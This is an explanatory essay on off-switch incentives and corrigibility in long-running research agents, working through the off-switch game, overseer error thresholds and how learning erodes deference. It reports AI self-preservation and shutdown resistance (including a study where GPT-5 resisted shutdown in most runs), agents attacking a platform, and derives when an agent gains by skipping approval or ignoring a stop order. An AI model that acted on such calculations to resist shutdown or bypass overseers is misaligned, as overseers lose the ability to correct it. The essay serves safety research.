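# Off-switch incentives in long-running research agents: when they hold, what they cost and how forged signals defeat them

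## What an off-switch incentive is, and which agents are in question

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by choosing and taking actions, such as running code, editing files, sending messages and starting other programs. An agent has an off-switch incentive when it expects to do better by letting people stop it than by preventing them.

Suppose an agent is considering an action. It can defer, which means proposing the action to its overseer (the person or team with the authority to stop the agent or approve what it does), waiting for the decision and abiding by it. It can also act at once or switch itself off. In theory, the off-switch incentive, Δ, is the value the agent expects from deferring minus the value it expects from the better of the other two options. If Δ is positive, deferring is the agent's best choice. If it is negative, the agent expects to do better by acting without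 asking the overseer or by switching itself off.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the off-switch incentive, using a model in which a person can press a robot's off switch and the robot can disable it. They proposed leaving the agent uncertain about how good its actions are for the people it serves. The agent can then learn from a stop order, because a sensible person gives one when the action would do harm. It would learn nothing about the action from a power cut caused by lightning. The proposal responds to an older argument that an agent certain of its goal has a reason to keep itself running.

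### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, sums up the argument by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver coffee, and it estimates a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects to deliver the coffee at most 95 times in 100. If it disables the switch first, that risk disappears. As long as disabling the switch takes almost no effort, that plan scores higher, so a robot that picks the highest-scoring plan will disable the switch even if nobody programmed it to fear death.

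Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for agents with many different final goals. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, make the argument for an agent that maximises a utility function, meaning a rule that scores outcomes. For almost any such function, the agent can reach a higher score if it keeps operating, so it has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. It also has an incentive to resist changes to its goal, because a future in which it pursues something else scores poorly by its current goal. Telling the agent about the mistake doesn't help, because it can understand that its programmers meant to give it a different goal and still score their correction as a loss.

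A simple program stops when somebody presses the button, so none of this applies to it. According to Soares and colleagues, the problem begins when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building a new agent that has no button.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) holds that the argument establishes less than its popularity suggests. Staying on may help with one of an agent's goals while conflicting with another, such as respect for what people prefer, so nobody can infer that the agent will resist shutdown without knowing all its goals and their weights. Thorstad also objects that the argument leaves out the cases that matter for human extinction, since a catastrophe would harm most goals and an agent might well accept shutdown to avert it. That objection matters less to someone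 running a research agent, for whom resistance during an ordinary task is bad enough.

Elliott Thornley published a more formal version in 2024, a theorem that Thorstad restates. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent that prefers the future with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and one with the opposite preference will reliably try to press it. Five of the assumptions are familiar from decision theory. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. This seems the obvious assumption to challenge, since the theorem wouldn't cover an agent that counted tampering itself as bad. Thorstad gives his dog as a counterexample. The dog would rather eat what is in its mouth but drops it on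 request, because its general preference differs from its preference once he has asked.

The coffee argument applies to systems that maximise a fixed objective and put no value on complying. An operator who hasn't established whether a particular agent is such a system can't assume either answer.

### Corrigibility

The general name for the property that the coffee robot lacks is corrigibility. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they require at least four things of it:

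1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to tell the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any agent that it builds must therefore be corrigible as well.

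An off-switch incentive is narrower than corrigibility, because it bears directly on only the "turn it off" half of the first requirement. In the basic off-switch game, the agent cannot appear to wait while misleading the person who decides, and it does not build other agents, so a positive Δ there does not show that the agent meets the second or fourth requirement. An off-switch incentive alone is therefore not enough to support a developer's claim that an agent is corrigible.

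Soares and colleagues also doubted, a year before the off-switch game appeared, that uncertainty about goals would be enough. Their example is an agent instructed to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers assume that they can voice dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent is uncertain what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because all its uncertainty is inside a formula that was wrong from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agent is instead uncertain about the person's actual utility and treats her decision as evidence about it. Much of the practical case depends on whether anyone can build such an agent without a flawed formula hidden in how it reads the evidence.

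### Three reasons for stopping

An operator sends a stop order to an agent twelve hours into a job, and the agent stops. There are three quite different explanations.

An agent may have stopped because of an off-switch incentive, meaning that it gains by stopping. It estimates that the overseer's decision will lead to a better outcome than anything it could do alone. It may instead have stopped without weighing outcomes, because its developers trained it to obey stop orders or because its instructions required it. Or the stop may have been a mechanical shutdown, in which the operator ends the agent's processes and withdraws its access from outside, without needing its cooperation.

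The theorems about off-switch incentives concern agents that stop because they gain by it. They assume an agent that computes expected values and takes the option with the highest. It's far from clear that this describes language models, which are trained to predict and produce text and which drive most current agents. Most of the evidence on language-model agents concerns training and instruction. Experimenters give a model a task, announce a shutdown and count how often the model interferes. In the study that Thorstad examines most closely, adding an instruction to comply cut GPT-5's resistance from around nine runs in ten to none. That is encouraging evidence about instruction-following, but it doesn't measure an incentive. The instruction might have changed the model's estimate of what its users wanted, or it might just have triggered a trained habit, and the count of completed shutdowns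 can't distinguish between the two.

The distinction matters because the explanations fail under different conditions. An incentive disappears when the agent becomes sure of its own judgement or comes to think poorly of the overseer's. A trained habit can fail in a situation unlike those in training, or when another instruction has a stronger effect. Mechanical shutdown fails when the agent, or a copy of it, is running somewhere the operator can't reach. A proof about an ideal maximiser is therefore no evidence that a trained model will stop, and even if a model stops in every test, that is no evidence that Δ is positive.

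### How capable and how autonomous research agents are

The agents in question are research-grade, long-running and high-autonomy. A research-grade agent can carry out research or engineering tasks that take a skilled person days, choosing the intermediate steps itself. A long-running agent works for days or weeks with only occasional contact with an overseer. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an autonomy scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI performs large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which is a sensible threshold for "high autonomy".

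The usual measure of how long a task a model can handle comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR figure of at least 16 hours, or two working days, for the company's own Claude Mythos Preview. The figure is a minimum because METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the model. Since the hours are those a skilled person would need, they indicate how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can safely run unattended.

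OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) makes the stronger claim that the company now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for a full automated researcher is March 2028. In mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. All of this is self-reported, and OpenAI's own AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

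Anthropic's figures, also self-reported, came later the same month. The company reports that, as of August, Claude "leads" (AL4) 26% of its AI research and development, and that more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above. No measured area has reached AL5. Mint puts the share Claude led at under 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, which carries the Reuters text, puts it at 1% in March. The rise is steep either way. Anthropic derived the index from internal records such as Slack messages, so its accuracy depends on how well those records reflect who did what.

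METR, an outside organisation, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's findings that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. AI contributes largely by assisting human researchers, although METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

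This is the most useful evidence because METR is independent, but readers can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks, the main alternative, may not reflect automation in real work.

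Agents do seem to have research-grade ability on well-defined tasks, and they do perhaps a quarter of the research at one leading company with high autonomy. But the public record hardly covers agents working for weeks with little supervision, and none of these figures documents it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of some 400,000 coding sessions up to April, found that people typically decided what to do and Claude decided how. Later Anthropic figures in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* show agents spending around 80% of session time waiting for human input.

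### What such deployments change

The models behind the theorems are small: typically one agent, one person and one decision. Four features of real research deployments fall outside them.

Over a long job, the agent keeps learning what its overseers want from each approval and correction, whether that evidence is stored in the model's weights or only in the notes the agent works from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that, with a rational overseer, the agent's incentive to defer shrinks towards zero as its uncertainty does, so the learning that makes an agent useful can also remove its reason to defer.

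The agent's overseers see little of its work. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software screened every action before it went ahead. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a human, by Mint's account. An overseer in that position decides from a summary, if at all, and the agent may well know this. The waiting time in Anthropic's coding sessions adds commercial pressure toward less oversight, because agents are held up waiting for human attention and would produce more if they needed fewer approvals.

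A long-running research agent runs beside other agents. OpenAI's researchers increasingly run four or more at once, counting the subagents that their agents start. The company paused part of its training this summer after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An agent that would stop when told may have handed part of its job to one that wouldn't. A calculation of Δ for a single agent misses this case, which the fourth requirement for corrigibility covers.

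A research agent reads text from many channels, such as prompts, files, tool output, web pages and notes from other agents. Any of these can contain a sentence that looks like an order to stop or permission to go ahead, so the agent has to work out who wrote it before using it as evidence of what its overseer wants. In Soares and colleagues' model, by contrast, the agent observes whether somebody has pressed the button, and in the off-switch game the person's decision takes effect directly.

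## Calculating whether the agent gains by leaving its off switch alone

The off-switch game covers a single decision. An agent is considering an action worth some amount, U, to a human. She knows U but the agent doesn't, although its only aim is to make U as high as possible. The agent moves first and can act at once, switch itself off or wait for her decision. Acting yields U, which can be negative, and being off yields zero. Waiting therefore yields U if she approves and zero if she refuses.

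Suppose a research agent wants to clear a shared disk so its next experiments run faster. It estimates a 90% chance that this helps, for a gain of 10, and a 10% chance that it destroys data somebody still needs, for a loss of 40. Any unit works if the gain and loss share it. The overseer knows whether anybody needs the data.

| Agent's choice | Job helps (90%) | Job harms (10%) | Expected value |
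|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −40 | 5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a faultless overseer | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait for an overseer who is wrong 10% of the time | +9 | −4 | 7.7 |

Without an overseer, the agent would run the job, because running it is worth 5 and not running it is worth 0. With an overseer who makes no mistakes, waiting is worth 9, so the agent gains Δ = 9 − 5 = 4 by waiting.

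### Why a faultless overseer makes waiting worthwhile

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the human's behaviour as a function π(U), the probability that she lets an action of value U go ahead. Then

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E[ ] means the average over everything the agent thinks U might be. The first term is the value of waiting, because the agent collects U only when she approves. The second is the value of the better alternative, either acting (worth E[U]) or switching off (worth 0).

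Their Theorem 1 assumes a rational human, who approves whenever U is zero or more and refuses whenever it is negative. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive if the agent gives some probability to U being above zero and some to U being below zero.

A rational human lets the action through when U is positive and cancels it when U is negative, so waiting gives the agent the larger of U and zero. For every U, this is at least as good as acting or switching off, so waiting can't be worse on average. It is better on average if there is some chance that she will overrule what the agent would have done alone. When waiting itself loses no utility, an agent that properly uses the information in her decision about whether U is positive can't be worse off for having it.

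With a rational human, Δ is also the smaller of the expected good (0.9 × 10 = 9) and the expected harm (0.1 × 40 = 4), so here it is 4. The agent would otherwise act, and it gains from waiting because the overseer would stop a harmful job. If the chance of harm were 30%, acting would be worth −5, so the agent would otherwise switch itself off. It would then gain from waiting because the overseer might let a good job go ahead, and Δ would be 7.

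Under these assumptions, high confidence shrinks the incentive but doesn't remove it. At a 1% chance of harm, Δ is still 0.4. Δ falls to zero only when the agent is completely certain what the human wants, because it then has nothing to learn from her decision. In that case, any chance that she decides wrongly makes Δ negative.

The result depends on the human's decision being connected to U. If she tossed a coin, the agent would expect to run the job half the time, so waiting would be worth 2.5, half of what it gets by acting. The result also depends on her knowing U. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an agent can do better by not waiting, even when the human is rational, because each has information the other lacks.

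### How many mistakes the incentive can survive

No overseer is faultless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

Now suppose the research agent's overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the job is helpful or harmful. Blocking helpful jobs lowers the agent's expected payoff by 9e, and approving harmful ones lowers it by another 4e, so waiting is worth 9 − 13e. The agent defers as long as that is more than 5, so e has to be below 4/13, or about 31%.

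For any two-outcome proposal, with p the chance of harm, L the size of the loss and G the size of the gain, an agent that would otherwise act defers only while

e < pL / ((1 − p)G + pL)

The numerator is the expected harm, pL, and the denominator is the expected harm plus the expected good. If the job is bad on average, so that the agent would otherwise switch itself off, the numerator is instead the expected good, (1 − p)G. An overseer who is wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the threshold can't exceed 50% in either case.

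The threshold for the overseer's error rate can be far lower than 50%, and it falls as the agent becomes more confident. At a 1% chance of harm, with the same gain and loss, it is under 4%, so the agent would no longer gain by waiting for an overseer who is wrong 5% of the time.

Assuming the same error rate in both directions conceals something that matters to anyone designing an approval process. If r is the rate at which the overseer refuses helpful jobs and m the rate at which she misses harmful ones, then in the example

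Δ = 4 − 9r − 4m

A one-point rise in the rate of wrongful refusals therefore weakens the incentive more than twice as much as a one-point rise in the rate of missed harms. A missed harm loses more value than a wrongful refusal (40 against 10), but helpful jobs are nine times as common as harmful ones. An overseer who approves everything has r = 0 and m = 1, which gives Δ = 0, so the agent loses nothing by asking her, but she prevents no harm. An overseer who catches every harmful job but also blocks half the good ones gives Δ = −0.5, so the agent would rather not ask. A team that responds to an incident by refusing anything doubtful may be weakening the incentive it relies on, at least in an agent that calculates this way.

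### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

Two outcomes are rarely enough to describe a research job. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, set out to cover any belief the agent might hold and any pattern of human error. They represent a human who makes mistakes as a rational one whose goal is sometimes reversed. With only two choices, a mistake always means picking the worse one, so this loses nothing. They then sort all the possibilities by whether U is positive or negative and conclude that the agent's best move depends on five numbers:

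- the probability that the action is good (0.9 in the example);
- its average value if it is good (+10);
- its average value if it is bad (−40);
- the probability that the human decides correctly when it is good (1 − r);
- the probability that she decides correctly when it is bad (1 − m).

The value of waiting is then the chance of a good action, times the chance that she approves it, times its average value, plus the same product for bad actions. In the example, this is 9(1 − r) − 4m, or 9 − 13e when both error rates are e. The correct formula is in the proof of the paper's main theorem. The theorem as printed multiplies the loss by the probability that the human decides *correctly*, which would make waiting for a faultless overseer worth 5 instead of 9 and contradict Theorem 1. The corollary that compares acting with waiting has a similar misprint.

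The five numbers are also slightly less general than Wängberg and colleagues claim. Averages are enough only if the overseer's error rate doesn't vary with the size of the gain or loss. Suppose half the harmful jobs cause a loss of 10 and half cause a loss of 70, which still averages 40, and the overseer misses 10% of harmful jobs overall. The five-number formula gives an expected loss of 0.4 from her misses. The true figure is 0.1 if all her misses are among the small harms and 0.7 if they are all among the large ones. In research, the large harms may well be the unfamiliar ones that a reviewer finds hardest to recognise.

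Theorem 2 of the original paper does allow for errors that depend on the stakes, but only for an agent whose belief about U follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). In that case

Δ = σ²E[π̇] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here μ is the mean of the agent's belief about U, and |μ| is the size of that mean, ignoring its sign. The variance σ² measures how uncertain the agent is. Pr(C) is the probability of a correction C, in which the human overrules what the agent would have done alone. The slope of π, written π̇, is how much the probability of approval rises when the action becomes slightly better. Its average over the agent's belief, E[π̇], is a rough measure of the human's rationality.

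The second term, |μ|Pr(C), is what the agent would expect to lose if corrections came at random, like a power cut. The first term is what it expects to gain because corrections aren't random. If the overseer tosses a coin, the slope is zero everywhere, so the first term vanishes and an agent with μ = 5 gets Δ = −5 × 0.5 = −2.5, which matches the coin-toss figure above. Waiting can be worthwhile only if better actions are, on average, more likely to win approval. More uncertainty makes the first term larger, so Δ tends to fall as an agent learns what people want. A designer might therefore be tempted to exaggerate the agent's uncertainty, which would make the agent less useful.

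Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the human as "noisily rational", meaning that she errs often when little is at stake and seldom when a lot is. She approves with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a noisier human. If we use this formula for π in the disk-clearing example with β = 10, the overseer wrongly refuses about 27% of helpful jobs but approves fewer than 2% of harmful ones, and Δ is about 1.5. If she got both wrong 27% of the time, Δ would be about 0.5, so Δ depends on which errors she makes as well as how many.

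The disk-clearing belief has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 15. A normal approximation with the same mean and standard deviation gives Δ ≈ 3.8 with a rational overseer, close to the true 4. But it puts the chance that the overseer overrules the agent at 37% instead of 10%, and the chance of losing 40 or more at about 0.1% instead of 10%. The approximation therefore gets the incentive roughly right here, but an assessor shouldn't use it to describe rare large losses.

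### An agent that has to learn what the overseer wants

In the models so far, the agent already has a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also models how the agent forms that belief. The human first sends a message consisting of her choices between pairs of options, which in the paper's example are risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The agent uses these choices to estimate her tastes, then decides whether to introduce a new recipe, keep the old one or ask her. If it asks, she compares the two recipes with some random error, so she is most likely to pick the worse one when they are almost equally good.

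The earlier conclusions mostly hold. An uncertain agent should always defer to a human who never makes mistakes, and an agent with no uncertainty should never defer to a human who does. In the realistic case, the agent is uncertain and the human is fallible, so whether the agent should defer depends on how uncertain it is and how often the human errs. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference but not sufficient.

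Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent learned from 30 noisy choices. Agents that kept only a single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred, while agents that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even with a crude approximation. Their theorem already guaranteed the first result. The second is more useful because it suggests that an agent can have an incentive to defer without calculating exact probabilities. They conclude that developers should avoid models that make predictions without any measure of uncertainty. That follows for agents that choose by expected value, but the implication is less clear for a language model that has learned to ask.

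Their version also assigns a cost to asking. With any such cost, an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to a faultless human, and an uncertain agent defers only if it gains more than that cost. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) separates the cost of asking from the cost of the human's review. If the agent asks and the human trusts it without checking, the asking cost is wasted. If she checks, the correction has to be worth more than both costs combined. In the disk-clearing example, a total cost of 3 per proposal would cut Δ from 4 to 1 and the tolerable error rate from 31% to about 8%. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the agent for messages. That's reasonable advice about the agent's reward, but review still takes up the human's time.

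How developers collect preferences also affects how much the agent values an overseer's decisions. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same three researchers point out that people who rate a language model's answers usually have to pick a winner, even when they can't rank the two. A rater in that position may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. The agent takes this inconsistency as a sign that she makes mistakes, so it values her decisions less. Letting overseers answer "I can't rank these" avoids this misreading.

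The signalling version also has gaps. The human has no reason to lie in the basic model, but when her choices are noisy she can sometimes do better with a misleading message. Benavoli and colleagues exclude that case by assuming she is honest. They also assume that the agent starts with the right prior (its probabilities before it sees any evidence), which they admit is unlikely in practice. The game also still ends after one decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the off-switch game as the one-step case of a longer interaction, but there the agent asks because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is uncertain about what people want.

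### Neth's objection

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even an agent uncertain about human preferences might not defer, either because it doesn't value learning or because it isn't certain that it will learn what people actually prefer.

The argument about learning starts from I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off, provided that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts that real agents will meet these conditions. A developer might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that uses ranges of probability where the evidence is thin, and both kinds of agent sometimes prefer not to know. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real agent can at best approximate it. An agent that knows this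 has to allow for the chance that it will update wrongly, which can make it rational to turn down free information.

The argument about preferences is simpler and, for an operator, more worrying. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth something between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly, so Δ is only 0.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants, Rob does better to book without asking. The threshold formula gives the same figure, with p = 0.1, an average loss of 5 and an average gain of 45. Alice's answer might mislead because of a bad connection, a strategic lie or self-deception. Neth adds that making agents assume people are always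 truthful isn't a sensible fix, because such agents would do poorly at many real tasks.

Rob would still be happy to *hear* Alice's answer, since he could ignore it, whereas deferring commits him to abide by it. The 31% threshold is also the overseer error rate above which the research agent would still expect the job to do good after the overseer had refused. An operator who sees an agent asking for permission therefore can't conclude that Δ is positive, because the agent may be asking without committing to obey the answer.

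A supporter of the off-switch game can answer much of the argument about learning. If the overseer's decision takes effect automatically, the agent doesn't have to interpret it. If the overseer also never makes mistakes, waiting does at least as well as either alternative in every possible case, so even an agent that is very cautious or bad at updating has no reason to avoid waiting. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that it matters whether the decision takes effect automatically. The argument about learning still applies when the overseer makes mistakes or the agent has to interpret her answer.

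Misleading answers are harder to deal with. The best reply is to give up the guarantee that the agent gains by deferring, and instead calculate whether it does in each case. Rob's threshold is tiny because his bad outcomes average only −5. If they averaged −400, it would be almost 50%. An agent with accurate beliefs stops deferring only when it expects more harm from the overseer's mistakes than from its own, and in that case people are better off, on average, if it goes ahead. Neth accepts that Rob is acting rationally and might still defer most of the time.

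But the reply works only if the agent's beliefs are accurate. Suppose the research agent puts the chance of harm at 1% when it is really 10%, and its overseer errs 10% of the time. By the agent's estimate, waiting is worthwhile only if the overseer errs less than 4% of the time, so it clears the disk without asking. Acting is really worth 5 and waiting 7.7, so the agent's overconfidence lowers the expected value of every such job by 2.7. Neth argues that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right reward function. Once answers can mislead, they have to specify the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the same dependence, citing earlier work by Ryan Carey in which an agent with a wrong prior about human rationality or values can remain incorrigible inside the framework meant to prevent it.

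Neth is right that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real agent will always defer, but it can still support an estimate if somebody has checked the inputs. Checking them is feasible for a 10% risk that comes up in hundreds of jobs. It may not be feasible for a one-in-a-thousand risk of something irreversible, which is the kind of case where Neth most wants the agent to wait.

### What an assessor has to estimate

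Most of these quantities need two estimates, one of the figure the agent uses, which determines what it will do, and one of the true figure, which determines whether that is good for anyone. If the agent has no identifiable figures of its own, as may be true of a language model, the formula shows what it ought to do but doesn't predict what it will do.

1. The probability that the proposed action does harm (p).
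2. The average gain if it helps (G) and the average loss if it harms (L), with the worst plausible loss noted separately. Both are relative to being switched off, which the game counts as zero. Stopping a job halfway may itself do damage, and then G and L need adjusting.
3. How often the overseer refuses actions that would help.
4. How often she approves actions that would harm.
5. Whether her errors become rarer or more common as the stakes rise.
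6. The cost of waiting, including the delay, the interruption and the reviewer's time. This comes straight off Δ.
7. How well the agent's stated probabilities match what happens, particularly when it says that harm is unlikely.
8. What else the agent could learn from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the human's decision as its only source of information about the objective. If it has others, it may do better to disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

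## Checking how the incentive changes over a long deployment

A research agent that works for a week may submit hundreds of proposals to its overseer and learn something from each answer. An assessor who calculates Δ on the first day therefore has to recalculate it as the agent's beliefs change.

Take an agent whose belief about an action's value, U, follows a normal distribution with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2. Its overseer never makes mistakes. Left alone, the agent would act, so Δ is the expected harm that she would prevent:

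Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. Suppose the agent receives observations of U whose noise has the same variance as its initial belief. After n observations, the variance of its belief is 4/(n + 1). If the mean stays at 1, Δ falls quickly.

| Observations | Standard deviation | Chance that the overseer refuses | Δ |
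|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 31% | 0.396 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 24% | 0.200 |
| 3 | 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 8% | 0.025 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.0042 |

Fifteen observations cut the standard deviation to a quarter of its initial value and Δ to about a ninetieth. Δ falls faster because a refusal becomes less likely and, when it happens, prevents less harm.

Holding the mean at 1 exaggerates how much Δ usually falls, because evidence also moves the mean. If the first observation lowers the mean to 0, Δ rises to 0.56, because the agent's estimate no longer favours either acting or not acting. Averaged over everything the agent might observe, Δ is about 0.022 after 15 observations. If the overseer is faultless, this average can't rise with more observations, because learning improves the agent's own decisions but can't improve the overseer's.

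In the disk-clearing example, ordinary experience could lower the agent's estimated chance of harm from 10% to 1% within days, which would lower the tolerable overseer error from 31% to 3.9%. Suppose the 10% estimate carries as much weight as a record of ten earlier jobs, one of them harmful. Ninety more jobs without harm would bring the estimate down to 1%. If the overseer is wrong 5% of the time, the incentive reaches zero after 67 of them. An agent that proposes a dozen a day would reach that point in under a week, without anyone changing its settings or noticing a fault.

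### When asking costs something

If the overseer makes no mistakes and asking questions doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, even a Δ of 0.0042 is enough to make the agent defer. But in the normal example, if each question reduces the payoff by 0.01, or 1% of what the agent expects the action to be worth, then after 11 observations the agent no longer has an incentive to defer.

In the disk-clearing example, suppose the chance of harm falls from 10% at the start of the deployment to 1% by the end, and the overseer is wrong 2% of the time throughout. By the end, Δ = 0.4 − 0.02 × 10.3, or about 0.19, so any delay that loses more than that removes the incentive. If a gain of 10 means ten hours saved, the incentive lasts only if the agent waits less than 12 minutes for an answer, compared with about three and three-quarter hours at the start. An overseer who takes an hour to reply therefore becomes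 too slow during the deployment.

Breaking the work into small steps helps the overseer, because a single command is easier to judge than a week-long plan. But it also means more questions, and an agent that asks before every file edit is close to useless. If the agent asks only about the whole plan, the delay is small, but the overseer will probably make more mistakes. An agent that weighs delay against mistakes will usually end up somewhere in between, so it will sometimes take actions it is unsure about without asking.

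An agent that no longer asks for approval may still obey a stop order, because an order that arrives unprompted doesn't require the agent to wait. In the example with a 1% chance of harm and a 2% overseer error rate, a refusal raises the chance of harm to about 33%, which is high enough that the job is no longer worth doing. The agent would therefore obey a stop order even though it wouldn't have accepted the delay of asking whether to proceed. If an operator relies on the incentive, the agent can stop asking for approval well before it stops obeying stop orders, but those orders only help if somebody is watching closely enough to send them.

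In a long deployment, unlike in the one-decision game, the overseer can also reject an action without switching the agent off. Suppose the agent has 99 other jobs to do, each worth 5. If it shuts down because the overseer disliked the disk job, it gives up 495. It might do better to drop that job and propose the next one, but that would be disobedience if she meant it to stop altogether.

The simplest remedy is to give her separate replies for "not this one" and "stop altogether". If she chooses the second, the agent can infer that she sees nothing worth doing in the rest of the list, provided she seldom picks the wrong reply. If ignoring a justified stop loses 40 and ignoring a mistaken one saves 495, the agent gains by carrying on when it thinks the chance of a mistake is above 7.5%. With nine jobs left, that threshold is 47%. A stop order is therefore more vulnerable early in a run, when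 there is more work to lose, whereas learning weakens the off-switch incentive later.

These figures come from repeatedly applying formulas for a single decision, with only a crude allowance for the future. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the repeated game to future work, as do Benavoli and colleagues.

### How obedience declines as an agent learns

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models how an agent learns a human's preferences. In each round, the human orders one of ten actions, and the agent sees the order before choosing what to do. Every action has ten features, and the human's preferences are the weights she puts on them. She knows these weights, but the agent has to infer them from her orders. She is noisily rational, so she sometimes orders an action that isn't the best. Obedience is the probability that the agent does what she ordered.

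They prove that an agent acting on its average estimate of the weights never does worse, in expectation, than one that obeys blindly. To do better it has to disobey sometimes. If the human never makes a mistake, the best policy is to obey every order, however much the agent has learned. If she does make mistakes, obedience declines until the agent follows only the orders that are actually optimal. (Milli and colleagues also use the symbol Δ, but for the agent's gain from autonomy, which is closer to the opposite of the off-switch incentive.)

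Their simulations show the same decline. The agent uses a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the weights under which the orders it has seen are most probable. When the human makes more errors, the agent can eventually gain more by disobeying, but it takes longer to do so because it learns less from her orders about what she wants.

If the agent's model is right, this behavior is not a malfunction, because the human gets better results than she would from blind obedience. Milli and colleagues then gave the agent wrong models. When the model lacked some of the features that mattered to her, the agent was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Extra, irrelevant features made the agent more obedient than necessary, but it still reached the best possible performance eventually. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include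 too many features rather than too few.

A wrong estimate of how often the human errs mattered less for the maximum-likelihood agent, because it only scales all the weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The ranking can change for the theoretically optimal agent, which combines the orders with a prior and uses the assumed error rate to decide how much each counts. This is a reason to be wary of choosing a design because it is optimal under a perfect model.

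They also propose a test for missing features. After only one order, the maximum-likelihood agent will follow it if some set of weights makes that order the best choice. Suppose an agent compares datasets by speed and cost, and its overseer orders one that is slower and more expensive than another because its licence is safer. No sensible weighting of speed and cost explains her choice, so the agent is probably missing a feature.

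The test works as follows:

1. For an initial period, the agent obeys every order.
2. For each of those orders, it fits the weights to that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to the same action.
3. If the share of matches is well below 100%, it keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement.

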